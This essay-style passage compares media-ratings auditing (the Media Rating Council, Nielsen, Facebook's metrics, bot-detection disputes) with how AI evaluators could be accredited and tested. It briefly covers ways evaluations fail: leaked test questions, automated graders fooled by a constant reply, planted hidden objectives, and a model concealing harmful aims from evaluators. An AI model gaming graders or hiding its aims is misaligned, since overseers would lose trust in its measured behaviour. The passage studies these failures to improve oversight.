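A newspaper auditor who doubts a sale can look for the copy, but an online advertisement leaves only a log entry. When a page loads, software records an impression, meaning one delivery of an advertisement, and nobody can check later whether a person was looking at the screen. Television ratings are even less direct, because a ratings company records what a panel of households watches and uses it to estimate what the rest of the country watches. A fault in the software or the panel can make every figure wrong without the company noticing, so an auditor has to examine the measuring system as well as its figures.

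An AI evaluator also produces its scores with a system of questions, testing software and graders. If that system is faulty, the evaluator will misjudge every developer it checks, so somebody needs to audit the evaluators too.

### The Media Rating Council

American broadcasters in the early 1960s set advertising prices using ratings that outsiders had hardly examined. A House committee led by Oren Harris held public hearings on the ratings from March 1963 to September 1964, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Weekly Television Digest (1963) reported that one ratings firm, Conlan, could not show that anyone had done its field work. The committee considered regulation but decided that the industry should police itself through independent audits, according to the Media Rating Council's *History of MRC*. The industry then set up and paid for the Broadcast Rating Council, now the Media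 Rating Council (MRC). The Justice Department reviewed the plan in July 1964 and found no breach of antitrust law, which mattered because competitors were agreeing on common standards.

Ratings companies did not have to accept the Media Rating Council's audits. In 2005, a U.S. Senate committee held a hearing on a bill to make Nielsen, the dominant television ratings company, accept them. One senator wondered "what happens to voluntary cooperation once things get tough", but Congress never passed the bill.

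The Media Rating Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process* requires a measurement service that wants accreditation to give the MRC complete information, meet its minimum standards, and undergo and pay for an annual audit. An outside accounting firm does the audit, but only the MRC may select and engage that firm, under a policy that its board restated in *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008). The service therefore pays its auditor but, unlike the Gujarat factories before the experiment there, cannot replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

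The accountants inspect code, test controls and watch the system process live data. Their report goes to MRC members, which include broadcasters, publishers, digital platforms, advertisers and agencies. Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* explains that a subcommittee votes first, and then the membership of about 170 votes. Companies that only supply measurements cannot join, so Nielsen cannot vote on its own accreditation. The board makes the final decision and can later suspend the accreditation.

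Only MRC members, the accountants and the audited service can see the audit reports. The public gets the standards and a list of decisions. The service's customers get more, because the MRC makes the service disclose information such as response rates, adjustments to the data and errors in published reports. A customer who knows that only 30% of the households approached agreed to join a panel can judge how far to trust the panel's data, even without seeing the audit.

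### Ads that somebody could have seen

An advertisement at the bottom of a web page may load without the reader ever scrolling down to it. The MRC therefore counts a display advertisement as a viewable impression only if at least half of its pixels are on the visible part of the screen for at least one continuous second. A video advertisement must meet the same pixel threshold for two continuous seconds.

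These thresholds are conventions, like the newspaper rule that a paid copy had to sell for at least half the basic price. An advertisement counts if it is 50% visible for one second, but not if it is 40% visible for ten seconds. Some large buyers thought this too generous and required every pixel to be visible. The MRC's definition was still a common starting point for them, though meeting it did not show that anyone had looked at the advertisement.

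An ad impression may come from a bot. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) uses the term "invalid traffic" for activity that should not count, whether from bots or other causes, and divides it into two classes. Companies can identify general invalid traffic by routine means, such as lists and standard checks. It includes web crawlers that announce themselves and visits from data centres known to be a consistent source of such traffic. Sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes bots that pass themselves off as people, takes advanced analysis, several kinds of evidence or substantial human work to find.

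Every digital service accredited by the Media Rating Council (MRC) must remove general invalid traffic from its counts. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic is optional, and the MRC accepts that even services accredited to detect it will miss some.

### Two figures from Facebook

In 2016 Facebook admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided the total viewing time from all views by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, when it should have divided by the number of all views. Facebook told one large advertising buyer that the average was probably 60% to 80% too high.

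In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people start each of two videos. On the first, 400 leave after one second and 600 watch for ten seconds. On the second, 900 leave after one second and 100 watch for ten.

| | Total viewing time | True average | Average by Facebook's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First video | 6,400 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Second video | 1,900 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 19 seconds |

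The true average for the first video is more than three times the second's, but Facebook's method gives the second a far higher average. The error grew with the share of people who left early, so it inflated the figures most for the videos that people liked least. An advertiser could not have corrected for it by taking 40% off every figure.

An auditor who compared the total with the logs might have found nothing wrong, because the recorded seconds could all have been accurate. Recalculating the average from its stated definition would have quickly exposed the mistake. Advertisers sued, alleging that the overstatement was really between 150% and 900% and that Facebook had known of it for more than a year. An error that large would require between 60% and 90% of viewers to have left within three seconds. Facebook said the error had not affected what it charged. It settled in 2019 for $40 million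 without admitting wrongdoing.

Facebook's "potential reach" figure caused a longer dispute. Before an advertiser buys space, Facebook estimates how many people the advertisement could reach. In 2017 an analyst, Brian Wieser, noticed that Facebook claimed a potential reach of 41 million Americans aged 18 to 24, although the census counted only about 31 million. Like the newsprint check, his comparison used an outside source to set a maximum. The claim was at least 32% too high, and 65% too high if only 80% of people that age used Facebook.

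Facebook replied that it did not design the estimates to match the census. Advertisers sued in 2018, arguing that the estimates counted accounts, including duplicate and fake ones, which Facebook described as people. They quoted an internal message in which a product manager called the resulting income "revenue we should have never made". The company, now called Meta, denied misleading them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that advertisers could seek damages as a group, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal.

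Meta did not bill anyone for potential reach, but advertisers could use the figure to decide how much to spend. An audit that covered only billed impressions would have missed that figure. AI evaluators should similarly check any figure that buyers or governments act on, even if the developer presents it as a rough guide.

### How Nielsen lost its accreditation

Nielsen's national ratings relied on meters in the homes of a panel. Normally a technician would repair a faulty meter or remove the home from the sample, but during the pandemic Nielsen limited home visits, and its sample shrank. Suppose 4% of panel homes have a faulty meter that records nothing, although the families watch as much television as everyone else. If Nielsen keeps those homes in the sample, its estimate of total viewing will be 4% too low.

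Undercounting viewers costs the sellers of advertising money, unlike newspaper fraud, which overcharged buyers. The Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television networks and distributors, demanded an audit. The MRC examined Nielsen's data for February 2021 and confirmed that it had undercounted viewers, S&P Global reported. The shortfall was about 2% to 6% among adults aged 18 to 49. The bureau said that such errors could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It had an interest in a large estimate, but the figure is plausible, since a 3% undercount on $10 billion of advertising priced by audience would cost the sellers $300 million.

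The MRC may suspend a service's accreditation when serious breaches of its standards or operational problems have harmed the service, but it must give 30 days' notice. According to the announcement printed in HispanicAd's *MRC to suspend Nielsen accreditation* (2021), the MRC gave Nielsen this warning about its national television service on 12 August. The board then voted to suspend accreditation from mid-September.

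Nielsen kept selling ratings while its accreditation was suspended. A year later the MRC still had a list of serious breaches, and Next TV's *Suspension Of Nielsen Accreditation Stays In Place As Nielsen One Launch Nears* reports that Nielsen's numbers remained the main currency for billions of dollars of advertising. Buyers and sellers needed a shared figure, and no other was widely accepted. Some of them began to try other suppliers. Nielsen regained accreditation for its national panel ratings in April 2023, about 19 months after losing it, but AdExchanger noted that the decision did not cover its new service, Nielsen ONE. The suspension gave Nielsen a reason to fix its problems, but a much weaker one than if customers could easily have left.

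### Accredited, and still in doubt

Nielsen's next system, Big Data + Panel, combined the panel with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions. A set-top box records which channel is on but not who is in the room, so Nielsen uses machine learning to predict the viewers' age and sex. The MRC accredited the system in January 2025.

Something then looked wrong. In the first half of 2025, measured viewing among people aged 25 to 54 was more than 10% lower on average than a year earlier, according to TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service*. People might have been watching less television, or the new method might have been assigning viewers to the wrong age groups. In September 2025 the MRC told Nielsen that to stay accredited it had to make four improvements:

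- use an independent source for its estimates of the total population that has each type of media
- predict viewers' demographics more accurately
- simplify how it weights the data and reduce the random error
- recruit more people from groups that the panel under-represented, such as Hispanic households.

Nielsen adopted the independent source in February 2026 and had made progress on recruitment, but it postponed the changes to its modelling and weighting from April to 31 August. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Status Update* (2026), issued in May, called the delay reasonable, kept the 2025 audit open and left the accreditation in place. Sean Cunningham, the head of the Video Advertising Bureau, told Marketing Brew (2026) that the slow process had been a "get-out-of-jail-free card for Nielsen". His members want higher ratings, but the timing supports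 his complaint. The last repairs were planned for about 14 months after the end of the period that raised the doubts, and advertisers bought airtime using the ratings throughout.

Nielsen was accredited that whole time. Accreditation meant that its process had met the MRC's standards when auditors examined it, but could not guarantee that a given night's rating was right. The MRC could have made this clearer by adding a public status between "accredited" and "suspended", such as "accredited, with unresolved faults".

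### The bots that announced themselves

Advertisers pay verification firms to keep their advertisements away from bots. The best known are DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security, and the MRC has accredited services from all three. In March 2025 Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* reported that advertisements for thousands of brands, many of them apparently protected by these firms' tools, had gone to bots for years. Adalytics is an advertising analytics company that competes with some of the firms it criticised.

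Adalytics obtained records from three harmless web crawlers, which visit pages for purposes such as archiving and security research. Every visitor in those records was a bot, so Adalytics could look for systems that had mistaken them for humans. One crawler, HTTP Archive, announces itself and has been on the industry's standard list of bots since 2013. A tool that IAS provides to publishers appeared to label as human 17% of bots that declared themselves and 77% of those that did not.

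DoubleVerify answered that these advertisements cost its clients nothing. A verification firm can act before the advertiser bids for the space (pre-bid) or after the advertisement has appeared. DoubleVerify (2025) said that it later caught known bots that got past the pre-bid stage and removed their impressions from the billable count. It also said that known bots made up less than 0.03% of automatically traded impressions when clients had turned on pre-bid protection. Even if that is true, the absolute number can still be large, since 0.03% of 10 billion impressions is 3 million.

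In the same reply, DoubleVerify disputed a publisher's test, reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which the company missed 21% of bot visits. DoubleVerify pointed out that these bots were disguised, which made them much harder to find than declared bots, and considered catching about 80% a good result.

The Media Rating Council (MRC), which rarely comments on its audits, also replied. *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) says that the MRC requires filtering of invalid traffic after an advertisement appears and discourages careless blocking beforehand. If a system refuses to serve certain bots, their makers can learn from the refusals and adjust the bots until they get through. The MRC also said that it had accredited DoubleVerify and HUMAN, but not IAS, for pre-bid detection in certain formats. It had not accredited the publisher tools from IAS and DoubleVerify that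 Adalytics described.

The 17% error rate, the report's most striking number, came from a product the MRC had never approved. An advertiser who saw an MRC logo on IAS's website could easily have missed that. In another case, recorded in Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, an MRC official had conceded that the MRC needed to be more explicit about what each accreditation included and excluded.

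The MRC's reply has two weaknesses. First, the MRC had not tested each of Adalytics's examples, although it believed the firms probably had records showing how they had classified each one. It urged the firms to share that information with clients and perhaps the public. But the MRC had access that Adalytics lacked, and its auditors could have drawn 500 of the known bot visits at random and checked how the firms had classified them. If the firms had caught 499, that would have nearly settled the argument. Second, the MRC's audits do not cover billing, so it could not say whether advertisers had paid for some bot impressions, as Adalytics said log files and invoices suggested.

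AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* gives several explanations from people in the industry for the missed bots. Some advertising platforms may not pass on the data that would identify a bot before the sale, and some lists of internet addresses may be out of date. The article also quotes a former IAS employee who claimed that the company ran its bot detection on only half of the traffic. The MRC says that none of the invalid traffic services it accredits use sampling. Both claims could be true if the employee was describing an unaccredited product.

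### The lawsuit and the sale

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising. DoubleVerify says it had detected every impression in Adalytics's report that it could find in its own records, and that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as showing its customers' advertisements had no apparent connection with it. On 27 April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let most of the case proceed. Tushnet (2026), in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, notes that the judge had to decide only whether the claims were plausible at this stage. The report's general disclaimers did not protect Adalytics because none specifically ruled out the damaging implication. The judge also counted against Adalytics the allegation that it had shown journalists a draft without asking DoubleVerify for comment.

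An outside tester without access to a firm's records can be sued over conclusions that only those records could confirm or refute. AI evaluators should send a developer their examples before publishing, with a short deadline for a reply, and state exactly which conclusions their data cannot support.

*Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that Nielsen completed the purchase on 30 November 2026. One company now estimates how many people see an advertisement and also checks whether those views come from real people. *Nielsen acquires DoubleVerify for $2.15bn* (Roseveare, 2026) reports that when the companies announced the deal, DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, promised "a single currency" that would combine Nielsen's audience figures with his firm's MRC-accredited data. Even if the MRC has accredited both sets of data, the combined figures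 may be wrong, because errors can enter when a system matches one set to the other.

DoubleVerify's sources of revenue are fairly reassuring because little of the money comes from sellers of ad space. Rijo (2026), in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*, reports that the company charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand impressions, and that platforms and publishers checking their own space supplied $18.9 million of its $205.6 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 9%. However, the fixed fee does not reward DoubleVerify for finding more bots, and customers have no simple way of knowing how many it missed.

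### Faults in an AI evaluator's own system

AI evaluators can make the same kinds of mistake as Facebook and Nielsen. Some test questions have wrong answers in the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports an expert recheck of questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and estimates that about 6.5% contain errors. Among the virology questions examined, 57% had errors. If every error were a wrong answer in the key, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%. A model that scored 97% would be suspect, because the most likely way to match wrong answers is to have seen the key.

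Leaked questions raise scores. Developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet, which often include published tests. Suppose a model can correctly answer 50% of a test's questions without having seen them before, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It gets that fifth right and half of the rest, so it scores 60%. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for this in 2024 by writing new questions in the style of a popular school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while many of the leading models showed little difference.

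Evaluators often use another AI model to grade answers, because paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers from both. It rejects 10% of the first model's good answers, because it dislikes their style, but only 2% of the second's. The measured scores are then

- first model: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56%
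- second model: 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 61%.

The five-point gap is an artifact of the grader. Graders can make much larger errors when someone tries to fool them. Zheng and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a program giving the same reply to every question could win 86.5% of its comparisons on one popular automated test. An evaluator should have people re-grade a random sample of each model's answers and publish how often their grades differ from the automated ones.

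Changes of method are harder for readers to notice. Suppose an evaluator gives last year's model a score of 40, improves its testing software, and gives this year's model 50. Readers will assume models have improved by 10 points. If last year's model scores 47 with the new software, the real improvement is 3 points. As with a changed circulation rule, the evaluator should publish both figures, which means rerunning at least a few old models whenever it changes the software, the time limit or the grader. Nielsen's customers needed the same comparison in 2025 to tell how much of the 10% fall came from the new method.

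An ordinary software bug in a test for a dangerous ability can lead a developer to treat a model as safer than it is. If a missing file makes 15 of 100 tasks impossible, even the most capable model will score no more than 85. A skilled person should complete every task in the evaluator's setup before any model attempts it.

### Who could accredit evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum should not be the accreditor, because evaluators would be voting on their own accreditation. The public overseer that Brundage and colleagues proposed would be a better choice. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has long accredited testing laboratories. But it also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models itself, so a separate part of NIST would have to do the accrediting.

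Whoever accredits AI evaluators should copy the Media Rating Council's (MRC) rule that the accrediting body chooses the examiners, even when the evaluator pays them. The cost could be a serious problem for small organisations. AdExchanger's *An Update On Nielsen's Reaccreditation Journey And What's Next For The MRC* reports that one MRC audit can take thousands of hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars, while Adalytics says fees can run to hundreds of thousands or even millions. The higher figures seem more likely for a large service, since a 3,000-hour audit costing $90,000 would work out at only $30 an hour. METR could afford such fees much less easily than Nielsen, so a common fund should pay to have non-profit evaluators examined.

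Accreditation should apply to a particular method. METR might be accredited for measuring how well models carry out long software tasks, for example, without being accredited for judging a company's security. The public notice should state what the accreditation covers and what it leaves out, in language a newspaper reader would understand. The accreditation should lapse when the evaluator makes a major change to the method. A yearly examination is too infrequent on its own, because METR evaluated three new Anthropic models between June and September 2026.

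The MRC keeps its audit reports confidential partly because they describe trade secrets. An AI accreditor would also have to withhold test questions, but it could publish the faults it found, the deadline for fixing each one, and whether the evaluator met it.

### Re-checks with known answers

Adalytics could test the verification firms because it knew that every visitor in its records was a bot. US law requires a similar check of medical laboratories. For many tests, an outside body sends each laboratory five samples three times a year, and the laboratory usually has to get at least 80% right. It must handle the samples as it would a patient's and may not send them to another laboratory for a second opinion.

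An accreditor could test AI evaluators by sending them models with known faults. Marks and colleagues tried something close to this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely, but an accreditor could repeat the exercise with many evaluators and models.

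Suppose an evaluator receives 20 models, 10 of them with a planted fault, and must find at least nine of the faults to pass. Its chance of passing depends on how reliably it detects faults.

| Share of such faults the evaluator can find | Chance of finding at least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

Without the ten sound models, an evaluator that declared every model faulty would get a perfect score. A good evaluator will sometimes fail by chance, so one failure should lead to a second test before any suspension. The figures in the table apply only if the faults are independent. If all ten are variations on one trick, an evaluator will find all of them or none, depending on whether it knows the trick.

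The accreditor should disguise its test models as routine evaluation work. If evaluators know which models are tests, they may assign their best people and spend twice the usual time, much as Newsday put on a show for the ABC's visit. Disguise is difficult because there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator usually knows who sent a new model. A developer could help by submitting an altered version of its model for a routine evaluation and telling only the accreditor.

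For ordinary test scores, a simpler check would do. The accreditor could keep several models unchanged and have every evaluator score them each quarter. If an evaluator's score for the same model rises from 62% to 70%, its method has changed, even if it hasn't disclosed the change. If one evaluator gives the model 62% and another gives it 75% on the same questions, either at least one of them has a problem with its method or they chose different settings, which their reports should state.

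These checks would work best for faults that somebody has already thought of. The MRC wrote in its reply to Adalytics that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected because the techniques keep changing. A model that developed harmful aims by itself might hide them in ways that no researcher has planted, so an evaluator could find every planted fault and still miss those aims. Accreditation might make this worse if evaluators all trained for the same examination, because they would then miss the same faults, and agreement among five of them would be little better than the opinion of one. The accreditor should therefore allow different methods, retire its planted faults often and pay outsiders who find a kind of fault that accredited evaluators missed.

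A known-answer test measures an evaluator's skill rather than its candour. An evaluator might report every planted fault, since it has nothing to lose by doing so, and then soften a real finding about a developer it depends on. To catch that, the accreditor would have to compare some of the evaluator's published reports with its working notes and any drafts the developer had seen.

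## Publishing findings and penalising false claims

The ABC could publish its own circulation figure, withdraw reports it no longer believed, rebuke a paper in public and keep it out of industry listings, but it could not fine a publisher or take one to court. The larger penalties for the frauds of 2004 came from prosecutors and from advertisers who wanted their money back. AI evaluators have less power than the ABC had, partly because the developer they examine can remove evidence from their reports.

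### The ABC's penalties

In an ordinary year, the audit report itself was the penalty for an inflated claim, because an advertiser who saw that the ABC's figure was below the publisher's could demand a lower rate. The ABC did not have to accuse anyone of lying, so it could publish corrections routinely.

This worked only if the audit report was right, and at Newsday several were not. Editor & Publisher reported that the ABC recalled its audit report for the year to September 2002, along with the publisher's statements for the same period, because it did not have enough information to verify the circulation. It also withdrew its approval of the figures for the two years before that. It could not replace them with correct figures because newspapers did not have to keep their records after an audit. Advertisers who had bought space in 2000 learned years later that the circulation they had paid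 for could not be verified. An AI evaluator's contract should require the developer to keep the logs and model versions behind a claim for several years after the report is published.

In 2004 the ABC also censured Newsday, Hoy, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Dallas Morning News, and barred them from filing statements for the six months to September. Poynter's *Ignoring the Elephant in Newspaperland* reports that the newspapers' trade association counted only the papers that had filed, and announced that daily circulation had fallen by 0.9% in a year. The four missing papers had claimed 230,000 to 250,000 buyers who did not exist, and Poynter estimated that including these papers would have added about half a percentage point to the fall. Barring them therefore hid about a third of a decline of roughly 1.4%.

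The ABC would have informed advertisers better by keeping the four papers in the listing with a warning and an estimate. Similarly, a leaderboard that catches a developer entering a special version of its model can label the score and keep it on the developer's record. If it deletes the score, later readers won't know that anything happened.

Censure did not drive advertisers away either. Poynter notes that a group of Long Island car dealers who were suing Newsday fought to keep their advertisements in it. Newsday had overcharged them, but presumably no other paper reached as many local customers. Nielsen's clients also largely stayed with it when it lost its accreditation. An auditor's public rebuke has little commercial effect on a seller that buyers can't replace.

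### What Newsday and its managers paid

Advertisers received far more money than the government. By December 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Newsday and Hoy had repaid their advertisers about $83 million and agreed to forfeit another $15 million to the United States. In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge the two companies. The papers admitted lying to the ABC, dismissed employees who had taken part, and began requiring named senior officers to attest personally to the circulation figures.

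The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a separate case against the papers' owner, Tribune, because a listed company's false records can mislead investors as well as advertisers. Tribune settled by accepting an order to stop violating the rules on accurate reports, records and internal controls.

On 29 August 2008 the nine people who had pleaded guilty each received five years' probation. A case update titled *Newsday/Hoy* lists fines for seven of them, ranging from $10,000 to $125,000, and forfeitures for four. The fines and forfeitures together came to $700,000. Edward Smith, who had prepared distributors for the auditors' interviews, had to pay $100,000. Louis Sito, the most senior, had to pay $115,000. The court ordered no restitution, perhaps because the newspapers had already repaid so many advertisers.

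How well these sums would deter another publisher depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose the papers had gained exactly $83 million by overcharging. A publisher that is caught then repays the gain plus 18%, or $98 million in all. On average, fraud is still profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 83 ÷ 98, or about 85%. The ABC's audits were far less reliable than that. If the chance were one in four, the total penalty would have to be more than four times the gain for fraud to lose money on average. The calculation leaves out legal fees, ruined careers and lost business, but a refund with a small addition is a weak deterrent to anyone who expects to escape.

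The refunds did help advertisers who were unlikely to recover the money on their own. Tribune set aside $90 million and sent letters to 40,000 advertisers, an average of $2,250 each. Few of them would have hired a lawyer to recover that amount.

The ABC acted first, in 2004, and the courts took four more years to finish. But the ABC could not question a distributor under oath or make Newsday repay anyone. The advertisers and prosecutors could, but they needed corrected circulation figures to work out what each advertiser had lost. An AI evaluator cannot punish a developer either, but it could publish a precise correction that helps a customer or regulator to act.

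### Why British newspapers stopped publishing their figures

A voluntary auditor can penalise only publishers that remain members. The Daily Telegraph left ABC UK at the start of 2020, when it was selling about 318,000 copies a day. It said that circulation was no longer the key measure for its subscription-based business. That May, after publishers complained that the monthly releases encouraged stories about decline, ABC UK began to let newspapers keep their audited figures private. News UK, which owns the Sun and the Times, chose to do this, and the Guardian and the Observer stopped publishing their figures in 2021.

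Publishers that kept their figures private still went through the audit and could show the results to advertising agencies. But small advertisers, journalists and anyone else who had relied on the public figures could no longer see them. By allowing private figures, ABC UK kept the publishers' fees but made its audits less useful.

British papers' print advertising had been shrinking for years, which reduced what they stood to lose by hiding their circulation figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that advertisers pay 5% less for space in a paper without a public audited figure, and that monthly stories about falling sales cost any paper £1 million a year in weaker bargaining. A paper with £60 million of print advertising would lose £3 million by hiding its figure, so it keeps publishing it. A paper with £15 million would lose only £750,000, so it stops. In a reversal of the process that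 filled the ABC after 1914, the 5% penalty probably shrinks too once famous papers stop publishing their figures, because a missing figure no longer suggests that a paper has something to hide.

AI developers are already in the position the smaller paper ended up in, because few of their customers insist on an outside evaluation and a frightening report could seriously harm their business. The White House accord sets no penalty for leaving. Governments could change this by buying only models that an accepted evaluator has examined, and stock exchanges and insurers could set similar conditions. A legal duty would be stronger than any of these conditions, because a developer could not opt out when the findings turned bad. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December 2026 what governments could do about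 embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### What AI developers let evaluators publish

Publishers had no right to edit an ABC audit report, but AI developers have rights over what evaluators publish. The terms differ between companies and sometimes between evaluators at the same company. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, announced in October 2026, with Apollo Research's at OpenAI, announced in November.

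| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Anthropic cannot veto findings | OpenAI cannot seek a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Describing redactions | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
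| Scope | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Four agreed claims, over four months |

Each arrangement puts six evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's categories should limit redactions, but Anthropic also interprets the categories, so in practice they restrict it only as much as it allows. A neutral person, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, could settle disputes about whether a passage belongs in a category.

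OpenAI can also ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company set out in September include time to fix findings before publication. A delay is sensible when an evaluator finds a way past a safeguard, because publishing it at once would help attackers. A finding that a developer exaggerated a test score is of no use to attackers, so it needs no delay. Computer security researchers commonly allow a company 90 days to repair a flaw, but that is long in the AI industry, because a newer model may be on sale by then. A contract should therefore set a maximum delay and let the evaluator publish a short notice in the meantime.

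The rule on interviews at OpenAI is stricter than anything the ABC's auditors faced. The ABC did not need Newsday's agreement to report that a subscriber had never paid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An attestation is valuable because the company takes responsibility for the statement and cannot later call it one employee's mistake. But the most useful thing an employee can tell an evaluator is often something that managers would deny.

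Limits on scope can restrict an evaluator more than redaction does. METR is to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. These projects are useful, but a developer that agrees the subject in advance can leave out the part of its work that worries it most.

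Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to embed evaluators with the access of employees. OpenAI's programme instead gives each team some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the vaguer White House accord and hopes it is a step towards the stronger promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said much the same. Mowshowitz and the researchers are right that the programme falls short of the pledge. "Employee-level access" was a claim about safety practice that outsiders could check, and within ten weeks they had found it false so far.

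### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest test so far of what an evaluator can learn inside a developer and how much of that the public can see. A small METR team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and used benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with records of training compute, staff numbers, employee surveys and AI use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

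Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that after October 2025 the score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

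The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the speed-up is 1.9. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and the normal rate was 13 points, the speed-up is about 1.5. METR recognised this problem, and its estimate was only 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but warned that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, a doubled rate means Anthropic makes an extra year of progress each year, and by METR's guess AI accounts for nearly ten months of it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster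 at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Overall progress doesn't speed up by the same factor, because researchers still have to wait for training runs to finish.

The most instructive part for an auditor is METR's review of a sentence that Anthropic had already published. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

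The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best estimate. But nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic left out its own doubt about whether the true figure was above or below 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate and AI to be a plausible cause. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

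An ABC audit report would have included the figure 1.97 beside "not yet by a factor of 2" as a matter of course, but METR could print it there only because Anthropic chose not to redact it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

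*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the study's most important finding for a government deciding how quickly to act. But the bottleneck analysis is missing, so readers who doubt the finding can't check the evidence and have to decide how far to trust METR.

Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. A developer with no veto over findings can still prevent a finding by dropping a check before it is finished. METR reported the change, as any evaluator should at a minimum. A better contract would not let the developer withdraw a subject once work had begun, except in a stated emergency.

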